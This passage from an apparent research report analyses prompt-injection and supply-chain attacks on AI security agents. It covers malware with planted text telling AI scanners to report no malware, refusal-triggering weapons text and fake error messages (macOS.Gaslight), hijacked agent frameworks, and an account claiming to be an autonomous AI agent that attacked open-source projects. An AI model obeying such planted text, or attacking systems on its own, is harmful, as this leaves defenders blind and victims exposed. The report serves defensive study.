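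The hostile program ran with the agent's access, but Milanov and Khlaaf didn't try to move to other machines, gain higher privileges or escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. If a company reviews libraries on a disposable machine that holds no credentials, the attacker gains control of very little. Milanov and Khlaaf reply that sandboxes have flaws too, and cite two that researchers had recently found in Claude Code's. That is a fair warning, but they didn't combine those flaws with their attack.

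The attacker must also get the agent to examine the altered library. One way would be to take over a popular library and publish a malicious update, as has happened to other open-source projects. If a company has an agent check each update automatically, that check would trigger the attack.

Friendly Fire fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for reporting security flaws. The researchers contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce the attack. The published account mentions no reply or fix. The researchers also released the test files, with a harmless program in place of the hostile one, so that others can measure the attack's success rate, which they did not report. AI Now uses the result to argue against rapid deployment of AI agents for cyber defense.

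### Tests on security products and their logs

Few published demonstrations target the AI features of a security product directly. The security company Sygnia attacked summaries in an extended detection and response (XDR) product, which combines telemetry from computers, networks and cloud services. Nakajima reports that Sygnia took a command in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, and added comments telling the AI to ignore the malicious log entries. A computer skips comments when it runs a script, so the attack tool still works, but the telemetry can preserve the comments in full.

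Sygnia manipulated the summary even though the command fetched a well-known password-stealing tool. Its attacker must already be able to run commands on one of the company's computers, which is more access than Tenet's attacker needs. Nakajima's short account does not name the product or the model, or report the number of trials or a vendor reply. It supports the claim that the attack worked at least once, but a buyer comparing XDR products can't learn much more from it.

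LevelBlue's proof of concept changed the source address in a summary of login records, and the company did get a reply from a vendor. The researcher planted text in the username and domain fields of a failed Windows login. Documentation had suggested that usernames were limited to 20 characters, which would leave little room for an instruction. The researcher submitted 120 characters in each field, and Windows logged all 240.

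LevelBlue told Microsoft about the field lengths in case Microsoft had overlooked them. Microsoft decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. LevelBlue had passed the record to a simple test chatbot with an unnamed model, so the decision was not a judgment of any Microsoft AI product. The Windows finding is still useful to defenders because anyone who can reach the login service can make a failed login attempt, and a field's actual limit may differ from the documented one.

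An attacker's text must get past field-length limits and other obstacles to reach a SOC agent. Seymour's DEF CON study was designed to follow planted text through all of them in a real company's pipeline. According to the abstract, the study will separate realistic effects from theoretical ones and identify defenses that only appear to work, but the abstract contains no results.

Those results would fill a large gap, because an attack's overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage. Suppose planted text survives in 80% of attempts, the agent's search retrieves it in half of those, and the agent obeys it in a third of the cases where it is retrieved. The attack would then succeed about 13% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.33), but a laboratory test that hands the text straight to the model would show a 33% success rate. A company that knew the three rates for its own system could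 also lower the overall rate by improving the stage that is easiest to change.

Tenet's nine-in-ten result covers more of this chain than most laboratory results do, because the planted text passed through Cloudflare's real firewall and log. But the test began with a person asking about blocked requests. It didn't measure how often people ask about them, or whether the agent would pick the planted entry from thousands of others.

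### What a working demonstration establishes

A proof of concept needs only one success to show that all the steps of an attack can work together on a particular version with particular settings. Friendly Fire doesn't report a success rate, but that doesn't weaken its central finding that Claude Code and Codex could run hostile code during a security review. Ghostjacking also shows that a blocked request can't be assumed to be harmless.

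A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work. Researchers can try many wordings and present the one that succeeded. If an attack has only a 5% chance of working each time, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). A real attacker can also try repeatedly, but in most of these attacks each attempt has to wait until an employee asks the agent about the right records.

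The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic or OpenAI can change a model or its approval classifier without any action by the customer, so an attack that worked in July may fail in December, then work again after another update. A company that wants to know its current risk has to repeat the test on its own setup.

### Market share and the number of vulnerable companies

Infosecurity Magazine reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to Ghostjacking. The claim seems to be based on the market shares the article gives for the products involved, 42% of the Fortune 500 for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog. These figures include all customers, whether or not they use an AI agent.

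Tenet's other figures measure different things again:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2,700 | Datadog keys that Tenet found in public |
| At least 48 organizations | Users of a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup |
| 6 companies | Confirmed Fortune 500 members among those 48 |
| More than 15,000 organizations | Tenet's estimate of how many have the vulnerable arrangement |

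The largest figure, 15,000 organizations, has the least evidence behind it. Antipov reports that Tenet extrapolated it from 73 public items about 48 companies, so Tenet estimated more than 300 organizations for each one it observed. Antipov adds that the estimate describes how widespread the configuration might be and isn't a count of break-ins. Antipov's article also gives 2,700 as the number of organizations with the Cloudflare setup, whereas SC Media and SecurityWeek both say that figure refers to Datadog keys. The two English accounts are probably right. One company can have several keys, so 2,700 keys could belong to far fewer companies.

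A Cloudflare customer is vulnerable to Tenet's attack only if it has connected an AI agent to its firewall logs, the same agent can change its DNS records, and no person has to approve the change. About 210 companies in the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare. If, purely for illustration, a third of them had connected an agent, a quarter of those agents could change DNS records, and half of those could do so without approval, about nine companies would be vulnerable.

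Tenet has confirmed six companies with a potentially susceptible setup. This is a minimum, because Tenet could find only companies that had left some public sign of how they use Cloudflare, and the real number may be several times higher. The number would also rise if more of Cloudflare's existing customers gave their agents permission to change settings.

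## Malware and software packages written to mislead AI analysts

Tenet and the AI Now Institute planted text to expose weaknesses. Since 2025, security companies have also found text aimed at AI models in malware, including malware from groups they link to governments. Most of this text is in comments or unused strings, which have no effect when the program runs, but an AI tool that examines the code may still pass them to a model.

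### Orders to report no malware

In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products and shares them with researchers. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as half-finished malware that its author had named Skynet. The program checked whether it was running on an analyst's virtual machine and tried to read a private key used for remote logins, but it only printed the data it collected and never sent it out.

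The author included an order for AI models to forget their instructions, act as a calculator and reply that they had detected no malware. When Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the order and continued the analysis. The test was small, but its result agrees with the later experiments in which newer models usually resisted crude overrides. Check Point did not know the author's motive, which may have been just curiosity.

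Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case of malware using prompt injection against AI detection. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security company Cisco Talos, later traced the technique to an older sample, FRUITSHELL. This script seems to date from January 2025 and gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Although it contains no code for generating prime numbers, its author added a two-line comment telling AI models that this is all the script does and that it needs no analysis.

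Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None of these scripts was a version of FRUITSHELL, so people had copied only the comment. Copying it took almost no effort, and they may never have checked whether it worked.

### A package that vouched for itself

Developers download much of their code from public registries, and some companies use AI to scan packages before installing them. In late 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious package called eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It imitated a popular tool for checking code. The attacker had included an unused line of text to assure the reader that the code was legitimate and had passed testing.

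When a developer installed the package, it copied the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. Koi Security reported almost 17,000 downloads, and The Hacker News (2025) later reported 18,988.

These downloads aren't evidence that the text fooled AI scanners. OSV's *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, listed the package as malicious on February 20, 2024, but npm left it online. The attacker kept publishing new versions, and the databases' warnings covered only an old one, so a developer could install the latest version without a warning, whether or not an AI tool had examined it. Koi says it doesn't know whether the text ever fooled a security tool.

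In this case the text helped defenders. Koi's scanner looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, and it flagged the latest version because of that line. Koi sells the scanner and so benefits from the story, but no vulnerability database had flagged that version.

### Text that makes the model refuse

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and often add separate safety filters. An attacker can therefore try to trigger a refusal before the model reports the malware, instead of trying to get the malware classified as safe.

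Anthropic publishes a string that, by design, makes Claude stop when Claude processes it. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on a personal blog, compares it to the harmless file that antivirus products flag so that customers can test them. According to the post, someone put the string on a Wikipedia discussion page, and an automated Claude session ended every time it fetched that page.

According to SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), the source code of the Shai-Hulud worm contains the same string to stop Claude Code from analyzing it. The worm steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the worm, published the code on May 12, 2026.

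The original evidence is less clear. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reports the string on the GitHub account of a user who had copied the worm's code, and in one of that account's repositories. The user had also proposed a change to make the worm run on another operating system. OX suspected that the user was linked to TeamPCP, partly because both used cats as a theme, but said it couldn't be sure. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analyzes the published source code in detail and mentions no refusal string.

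The string may therefore have been on the GitHub pages around the code and not in the worm itself. There, it could interfere with Claude only when Claude read those pages, whereas a string inside the worm could spread with every infected package and disrupt scans at many companies.

A June 2026 wave of attacks, known as Hades, put text meant to mislead AI analysts in the malware. The attackers published infected packages on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python code. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) counts 37 infected files across 19 packages in the wave that researchers detected on June 8. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* identifies 23 more, including infected versions of real tools that biologists use. By then anyone could reuse the worm's code, so it's uncertain whether TeamPCP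 was responsible.

The main malicious file in these packages began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text on a forbidden subject. SC Media reports that the comment included a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons, probably to make the model refuse. OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026) gives the same explanation.

StepSecurity, another company that examined Hades, describes the text as an order to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. The attackers may have tried both methods at once or used different text in different files. Socket says the text could make the model in a badly designed scanner refuse, become confused or reach a premature verdict. It also calls the technique "not a magical bypass", because detectors that don't use language models still work on the rest of the file.

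### A test of the refusal method

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested the refusal method for the security company JFrog, using a real Shai-Hulud sample from npm that opened with text resembling secret documents about weapons. Cohen gave the file to several models through chatbots, APIs and the coding agent Claude Code, and to one model running locally.

Claude refused in every setup. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but Google's safety filter blocked the answer when Cohen used the programming interface. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local version of Qwen all read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

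Cohen watched some responses as they appeared and saw the model flag the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text, before the filter replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal. The blocked models had not classified the file as safe, so a company that tested only whether planted text could produce a false "safe" verdict would have missed this weakness.

This result makes it harder to rank models by how well they resist attack. Claude models were among the most resistant in Shah's tests and in Choi and colleagues' study, but Claude was the easiest model to stop in Cohen's test. The caution that keeps a model from helping with weapons can also make it easier for an attacker to end an analysis.

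Cohen tested one file and does not report the model versions or the number of runs. Vendors often adjust their safety filters, so the results for each product may already have changed. The explanation of how the attack works should stay valid for longer, because any filter that blocks dangerous subjects could also block the analysis of malware that mentions them.

A refusal, like any unfinished analysis, helps the attacker only if the company's software then lets the file through. If the software sends the file to a person instead, the planted text has drawn attention to the malware.

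### macOS.Gaslight and the false errors

In June 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described Mac malware filled with false reports of technical failures, which try to make an AI agent end its analysis. SentinelLABS named the malware macOS.Gaslight because of these reports. Someone had uploaded the file to VirusTotal on May 22.

Gaslight can copy browser data, command histories and the file in which macOS stores passwords. Its operator controls it through the messaging service Telegram and can run commands on the infected computer. The malware removes its Telegram access token from its error messages so that defenders can't recover the token from them. The entry that restarts the malware is disguised as an Apple system service.

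SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a group of macOS malware operations aligned with North Korea. Apple's built-in malware scanner detects Gaslight under a family of rules that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean activity. A related sample also matches a second Apple rule with the same association. SentinelLABS doesn't explain how it first connected these rules to North Korea, so readers can't fully check the attribution.

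The text written for AI models takes up 3.5 kilobytes and consists of 38 invented system messages. Some are error messages about an expired access token, a lack of memory or disk space, or an operation that has failed repeatedly. Others are false warnings about injection vulnerabilities and problems in the code. The author surrounded the messages with formatting that imitates how an AI analysis tool separates its own instructions from the file it is examining. According to SentinelLABS, the aim was to make the model abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

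Fake error messages may work on a model that would ignore a direct order. An order to call a program harmless is suspicious because legitimate software has no reason to contain one. But agents encounter real errors in their normal work and have to respond to them. For example, an agent whose access token has expired should stop and report the problem.

The attacker also doesn't need the model to declare Gaslight safe, which would require it to find an innocent explanation for code that copies stored passwords. If the model is convinced that it has run out of memory, it can stop without judging the code. It might fail to finish the report even if it rates the file as highly suspicious.

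The warnings about injection could give a careful model another reason to stop. If it decides that the file is trying to attack it, it might refuse to read further. That would be sensible in many jobs, but a malware analyst has to read hostile files.

Earlier experiments give this explanation some support, since Pandey, Bhujang and Nakajima all misled models with imitated structure. But they were trying to change the model's conclusions, not to convince it that its tools had failed. SentinelLABS does not report testing Gaslight's text on a model.

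The attack may also be unreliable, because its formatting has to resemble that of the victim's own analysis tool, and companies build these tools differently. A model might also treat so many unrelated failures at once as suspicious. The software running the agent tracks whether its token has expired, so a well-designed tool could check a reported error before stopping.

Gaslight had predecessors, although some coverage called it the first malware of its kind. SentinelLABS credits Check Point's 2025 report and mentions Hades and the Shai-Hulud string. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* also notes these earlier cases. SentinelLABS considers the number of messages and the imitation of an analysis tool new, since the earlier examples each used a single block of text.

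### Later samples and a wider search

In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reported an attack on a target in Ukraine that used refusal text, which is meant to make an AI model refuse to analyze the malware. UAC-0099, a group that ESET describes as aligned with Russia, used a script to install MATCHBOIL, which downloads further malware. The group had added a comment to the script asking for help building a nuclear weapon. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked for tools that human analysts use, so the comment seems to be part of a wider effort to obstruct analysis.

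GuardBreaker is better evidence of real use than Skynet or Gaslight, because ESET links the text to a particular attack by a known group. MATCHBOIL, which only UAC-0099 is known to use, also makes it unlikely that the script was only an experiment. ESET doesn't report whether the target had an AI scanner or whether the comment stopped one.

ESET also describes an npm package designed to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The main file repeated a short, flattering phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code. If each copy took five tokens, 40,000 copies would take up 200,000 tokens. A scanner that cut off the file at that point would never pass the malicious code to the model. This attack can work without deceiving the model or getting it to follow instructions, but an ordinary program can easily detect the repetition.

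Fetterman's study is the broadest look at malware that contains text written for AI models. Cisco Talos actively searches for such malware, and Fetterman examined 84 samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the best techniques produced the result the attacker wanted about 35% of the time. That success rate is quite good for a comment that takes a minute to write, though it would be poor for an attack that took much more work.

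A search for familiar phrases can find a copied comment or a demand to ignore instructions, but Choi and colleagues' cover stories looked like ordinary descriptions of security software. A defender could read them but would have had to know that they were false. Fetterman's argument that defenders can always detect such text, because it has to be readable for a model to understand it, is therefore too optimistic.

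### What a recovered sample proves

A recovered sample shows that someone put text for AI models into a file. The text helps the attacker only if an AI tool receives the file and passes the text to a model, the text changes the result, and the company relies on that result. For Gaslight, SentinelLABS provides evidence only that someone put such text in the file. It examined the file without running it and reports no victim.

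When SentinelLABS published its report, none of the static engines on VirusTotal, which examine a file without running it, detected Gaslight. That doesn't show that the text worked either. Those engines mostly look for known code and other technical features, so the fake error messages are unlikely to explain the failure.

The OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, claims much more than the evidence supports. It says that Gaslight causes analysis tools to misinterpret the malware or stop, "enabling data theft and system compromise", and classifies the case as an incident in which an AI malfunction contributed to harm. SentinelLABS described what the malware's author was trying to do but reported no such malfunction.

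When malware harms people, the planted text may have played no part. A developer who installed a Hades package without scanning it could lose passwords whether or not the text worked on AI tools. To show that the text mattered, an investigator would need a record of an AI scanner clearing the package or refusing to analyze it, and evidence that the company installed the package as a result. Running the same scanner on a copy without the text would show whether the text caused the mistake.

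The author's intentions can also be uncertain. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, who attack computer systems with the owner's permission. Fetterman cites a Google report that it was used in real attacks. Both could be true, because criminals often use tools that testers have published. In that case, the person who wrote the comment may not have been a criminal.

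Investigators can also mistake other text for an attack. Dataminr (2026) reports that TeamPCP's announcement on Telegram contained a hidden sentence asking for an ethical answer without sexual content. Dataminr then saw the same sentence in at least twelve places in its own analysis session, including between calls to its tools, and concluded that the attackers were probing AI analysis systems. It's hard to see how a Telegram post could insert text in all those places. Dataminr's own AI software may have added the sentence, in which case it wasn't evidence about TeamPCP.

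The samples researchers recover may make these attacks look less effective than they are. Suppose attackers release 100 files with planted text, and the text gets 40 of them past AI scanners. If researchers find 90% of the 60 files that failed but only 30% of the 40 that succeeded, they will have 54 failures and 12 successes. The success rate among the recovered files would be 18%, less than half the true rate of 40%.

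Planted text can also make malware easier to find, as it did for Koi. This could offset some of the bias, but mainly for obvious text that a scanner already searches for. A convincing cover story might both fool the AI tool and escape a search for suspicious phrases. Companies could look for such cases by keeping the files that their AI tools clear or refuse to analyze, then rechecking them when other evidence shows that a file was malicious.

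## Intrusions through the software that connects AI agents to other systems

Text that an attacker plants in a log or file works only if it misleads the model. An attacker who controls the orchestration layer can change the agent's instructions, feed it false data or take its credentials even if the model makes no mistakes.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 11, 2026) describes the leading models as "highly resilient to direct compromise" but says the libraries, connectors and configuration files around them can be vulnerable. That seems to overstate the models' resilience, since researchers have fooled several of them with planted text. But most of the intrusions investigators have documented so far went through ordinary software, using methods older than AI agents.

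### Five ways to attack the orchestration layer

The simplest way in is an exposed interface. Orchestration software usually has a web page or programming interface where staff give agents tasks and change their settings. If the company leaves it open to the internet without a login, a stranger can use it as an employee would. With a SOC agent, they could ask which alerts are open to learn what the defenders have noticed. If the agent has response tools, they could also order it to isolate a server. Criminals also leave systems exposed. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google learned from an exposed server how one attacker's AI agents worked. The server also held data stolen from victims.

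Agent frameworks, the ready-made code that developers use to build agents, have bugs like other software. A serious bug can let an outsider run programs on the machine that hosts the agent. That machine often stores the agent's instructions and the credentials for its tools, so the attacker could add a standing instruction to close every alert about a particular address. Training the model to distrust log entries wouldn't help, because the new instruction would appear among the operator's instructions.

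An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can bypass the agent. With the agent's key to the SIEM, they could search the company's logs directly, and the searches would appear under an account that may normally run thousands a day. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes attackers stealing the access tokens of third-party online services and using them to copy data in bulk without attracting attention.

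Access to the model alone is less useful to an attacker, but it can still disrupt a SOC agent's work. In its August Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. If a SOC agent used the same account, the requests could reach the provider's usage limit and stop the agent from sorting alerts. CrowdStrike doesn't report that this happened.

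Attackers can also get in through altered software packages. An agent framework may depend on hundreds of packages that other people maintain, and a malicious version of any one can run with the agent's access. On a SOC's server, it could copy the logs the agent reads or change a verdict before the analyst sees it.

An attacker can also set up a fake tool server, which imitates a service that the agent is supposed to query. For example, if a SOC agent uses MCP to look up addresses in a database of known threats, a fake version of that database would receive every address the team is investigating. It could also list the attacker's own address as harmless, and the agent might then reach the wrong verdict even if its reasoning was sound.

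### Exploited platforms and fake servers

Attackers have used at least some of these methods against real companies. In its Global Threat Report (February 24, 2026), CrowdStrike says that attackers exploited vulnerabilities in AI development platforms to keep long-term access to their victims' systems and deploy ransomware. Others published AI servers that impersonated trusted services to intercept sensitive data.

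CrowdStrike's announcement gives no platform, victim, date or number of cases for either attack. Its figure of more than 90 organizations refers to malicious prompts, so it doesn't show how common these attacks were. The ransomware suggests the attackers treated the AI platform like any other vulnerable server, as a way into the rest of the network. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether any of them tried to control an agent after breaking in.

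### The Mastra packages

On June 17, 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's hijacked account to publish malicious versions of the npm packages for Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) reconstructed the attack in detail.

On the morning of June 16 (UTC), the attacker published a harmless package called easy-day-js, which imitated a date library that developers download 57 million times a week. At 01:01 the next day they released a malicious version, and at 01:20 they added it as a dependency in new versions of the Mastra packages. The added dependency was the only change to the main package.

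When a developer or an automated build system installed one of these versions, the malicious code ran immediately, even if nobody used the package afterward. It downloaded a program that let the attackers run commands on the machine. This program copied browser histories, looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and reported what software the machine had, including security products. On some machines, the attackers then installed a second backdoor, configured Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore a Windows system folder, and set up a service with the highest privileges.

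Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency and overlaps with the group CrowdStrike calls Stardust Chollima. The list of wallets suggests that the attackers chose Mastra to reach developers' computers and may not have cared what the agents did. But if a security team had built its agent with Mastra, the same program would have let the attackers run commands on the agent's server and look for credentials there.

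The size of the attack is less certain. CrowdStrike refers to "131 trusted Mastra AI frameworks", but these were packages belonging to one framework. Microsoft counted more than 140 packages. According to Penligent, Mastra removed 110 malicious releases and deprecated another six that it couldn't remove, for a total of 116. Mastra had initially prepared patches for 131 packages, which may be the source of CrowdStrike's figure.

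*Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026) puts the packages' combined downloads at more than 1.1 million a week. Far fewer people would have installed the malicious versions. By 11:57 p.m. Pacific time, apparently on the evening of the attack, Mastra had dealt with every malicious version it had identified, so most were probably available for less than six hours. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 37,000 would have occurred in that time. One project can download dozens of these packages at once, so the number of affected machines would be smaller still. Microsoft gives no count of victims.

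### Security scanners and AI gateways

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report covers attacks by the criminal group TeamPCP. In late March 2026, TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular projects on GitHub, where developers store and share code. The projects included Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities, and others associated with Checkmarx, a company that sells code-scanning tools.

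Another was LiteLLM, a gateway that lets one program use models from many providers. The attackers got in through compromised PyPI packages and malicious proposals to change the projects' code. They then added a program that stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the systems where companies build their software. Google says they made money from these credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups. It also says its incident responders handled numerous cases, but it doesn't give a number or name the victims.

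LiteLLM would be a particularly useful target in a SOC because, as a gateway, it holds the keys for every model it connects to, and all the prompts and answers pass through it. An attacker who controlled it could read the logs sent to the model and change a verdict in the model's answer from "malicious" to "benign". Google reports only that the attack could have exposed many companies' model keys. It also warns that intruders could use a company's own AI systems to find and copy sensitive data, but does not report that TeamPCP did this.

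The same report describes malicious "skills" for OpenClaw, an AI agent with broad access to its user's computer. A skill is a package of instructions and code that gives the agent a new ability. In February, researchers at VirusTotal reported skills with hidden routines that could run commands on the user's machine. OpenClaw now uses VirusTotal's Code Insight to check every skill in its marketplace. Code Insight uses a language model to examine code, so attackers have a reason to write skills that mislead it.

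According to Google's September report, as summarized in SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), TeamPCP published altered copies of MCP servers and added malicious code to projects that AI coding assistants download. Its credential stealer also hid files in the folders where tools such as Claude Code and Cursor keep their settings.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* explains how some of the altered packages passed automated trust checks. TeamPCP took tokens from the memory of machines that build software on GitHub and used them to publish its own versions. In the Mastra case, by contrast, Microsoft noticed the malicious release because someone had published it by hand, whereas earlier versions had come from the project's automated build system. A release made with that system's own token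 would look much more normal.

The group collected credentials for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. In other cases from the same period, extortionists stole companies' models, source code and prompts. A SOC's prompts could help an attacker build a private copy of its agent and rehearse attacks on it.

Markovic's account of the November report mainly covers attackers' own AI frameworks and describes no new attack on the software that connects a company's agents to other systems.

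### hackerbot-claw

Attackers had already broken into Trivy a month before TeamPCP's announcement. Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven open-source projects. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) investigated the campaign for StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems.

The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma accepts this, and the constant scanning and quick revisions are consistent with it, but the main evidence is the account's own description. A person could have used the same flaws to break in without AI.

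Most of those flaws were in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, such as tests, when someone proposes a change to a project. Several of these projects had jobs that ran an outsider's code with the project's permissions, whereas a safe job gives that code no access to the project's secrets. The attacker only had to propose a change with a command in it.

Trivy suffered the most damage. On February 28 at 03:28 UTC, one of its jobs ran the attacker's code, which stole an access token. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used the token to vandalize the project's front page. They also did the following:

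- made the project private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place
- deleted all the releases on GitHub from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1
- published a suspicious file in Trivy's extension for a popular code editor.

Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, restored the project, withdrew the file and revoked the token used to publish it. The company said that people who installed Trivy through package managers or container images should not be affected. Pillar Security describes a prompt in this campaign that directed developers' AI assistants to do the attacker's work. The altered extension may have delivered that prompt.

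Another target was a Datadog scanner that checks the files companies use to set up cloud systems. The attacker hid commands in file names, and an automated job passed the names to a program that could run them. Like SQL injection, this kind of flaw has a proper fix. Within nine hours, Datadog changed how the job handled the names and limited who could start it. Sharma's evidence that the commands ran is indirect, mainly an unexplained gap of about two and a half minutes in the job's log.

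That may be partly why the totals differ. Sharma's post says in one place that the attacker's code ran in at least four of the seven projects and in another that it ran in at least six, while InfoQ (2026) reports five.

### The AI code reviewer

The attacker also tried and failed to mislead an AI model. The ambient-code project used Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to review proposed changes. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md for guidance about a project. The attacker proposed a change that replaced this file with instructions to add a message to the project's front page, save the change and post a comment approving the proposal. In a second attempt, the attacker rewrote the instructions to look like the project's normal review policy.

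Claude Code refused both times. It began each review with a warning about the prompt injection and recommended that the maintainers reject the changes. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

This was a harder test than a sentence in a log, because the orchestration layer presented the attacker's file as the project's own guidance. But two refusals are weak evidence that such attacks rarely work. An attack that works half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and Tenet reported that its Ghostjacking attack usually worked on the same model. The attacker also asked for obvious vandalism, while Tenet's text proposed a plausible repair.

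The reviewer's limited tools also provided some protection. The project carelessly let any GitHub user start a review, but the reviewer could only read proposals and issues and post comments. Sharma points out that it couldn't have changed any files even if it had followed the instructions. It could still have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a maintainer to accept the malicious change.

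### How many of these attacks hit AI security products

The incidents fall into three groups by target: AI components of security products, security products without AI, and AI tools used for purposes other than security.

| Target | When | Group |
|---|---|---|
| AI development platforms | 2025 | AI tool used for something else |
| Users of fake AI servers | 2025 | AI tool used for something else |
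| OpenClaw users, through malicious skills | February 2026 | AI tool used for something else |
| Trivy, by hackerbot-claw | February 2026 | Security product without AI |
| Datadog's scanner | February 2026 | Security product without AI |
| ambient-code's AI reviewer (attack failed) | February 2026 | AI tool used for something else |
| Trivy and Checkmarx, by TeamPCP | March 2026 | Security products without AI |
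| LiteLLM | March 2026 | AI tool used for something else |
| Mastra | June 2026 | AI tool used for something else |
| Users of altered MCP servers | April to June 2026 | AI tool used for something else |

None of the ten incidents is known to have affected an AI component of a security product. Three involved security products without AI, and seven involved AI tools used for purposes other than security. The table leaves out hackerbot-claw's other four targets, which were not security products and which it attacked through the build system rather than an AI tool.

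The AI code reviewer comes closest to being a security product, because some companies use the same kind of tool to look for security problems. Counting it as one would add one failed attack to the first group.

Some of the classifications are uncertain. CrowdStrike doesn't say what the victims used their AI platforms for, so one of those victims could have been a security team. Mastra and LiteLLM are general-purpose components, so a company could have built its SOC agent with either. A team can check its installation records for the malicious versions to see whether its own agent was affected.

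An attacker might also have access to a SOC agent without knowing it. Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal server that organized more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. If one of those keys belonged to a security team's agent, the attacker might not be able to distinguish it from the others without trying it.

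## How common these attacks are

Attackers have broken into software that AI agents depend on and have put text meant for AI models into malware, but these cases don't show how common either kind of attack is. Measuring that requires counting attacks in a known population. Several security companies and research groups have published counts of related problems, but none includes an identified attack on an AI agent in a security operations center.

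### More than 90 organizations

The best-known count of victims is from CrowdStrike, which reports that attackers exploited legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025. The attackers used malicious prompts to make the tools generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

The executive summary of CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* does not name the campaigns, victims or AI products behind the figure of 90 organizations. It identifies two other attacks that CrowdStrike's announcement had mentioned only in general terms. Since April 2025, attackers have used a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI agents, to steal credentials and install malware, including ransomware. Later that year, someone published a fake copy of the MCP server for Postmark, an email service, which forwarded users' emails to the attacker. Neither attack relied on malicious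 prompts, so neither explains the figure.

The cases could all come from one campaign or from dozens. CrowdStrike doesn't report that any of the tools was a security agent. The attackers' goals included cryptocurrency, which a SOC agent rarely has access to, so the targets were more likely developers' computers than security teams.

It's also unclear how the prompts reached the tools. A tool might have read them in outside data, which would be indirect prompt injection. But malware already running on a computer can also start the owner's AI tool and give it a prompt. Pillar Security described a similar use of developers' AI assistants in the hackerbot-claw campaign. An attacker who works this way has already broken in, so teaching the model to distrust outside text would not keep them out.

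CrowdStrike also doesn't say how many organizations it could observe or how many of them used the tools, so readers can't calculate what share was affected. Ninety affected organizations would be 90% of 100 that used the tools, but only 0.3% of 30,000.

According to SiliconANGLE, CrowdStrike reported in August that access to AI models made up 16% of the techniques it observed over the year from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. That share could rise simply because other techniques became rarer. CrowdStrike also caught one attack on a honeypot, a decoy system. The attack carried a malicious MCP configuration designed to collect settings and send them out. This shows that somebody is trying such attacks, but one capture can't establish how common they are.

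### Instructions on web pages

Planted text is easier to count on the public web, where researchers can search billions of pages without any company's permission. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a project that stores copies of web pages. Google searched several Common Crawl archives. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used its own telemetry, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* used telemetry from the security company Forcepoint.

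| Who counted | What they searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages |
| Google | Archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each | 32% more malicious instructions in three months, with no number |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' telemetry, with no total | 12 published cases |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry, with no total | 10 published cases |

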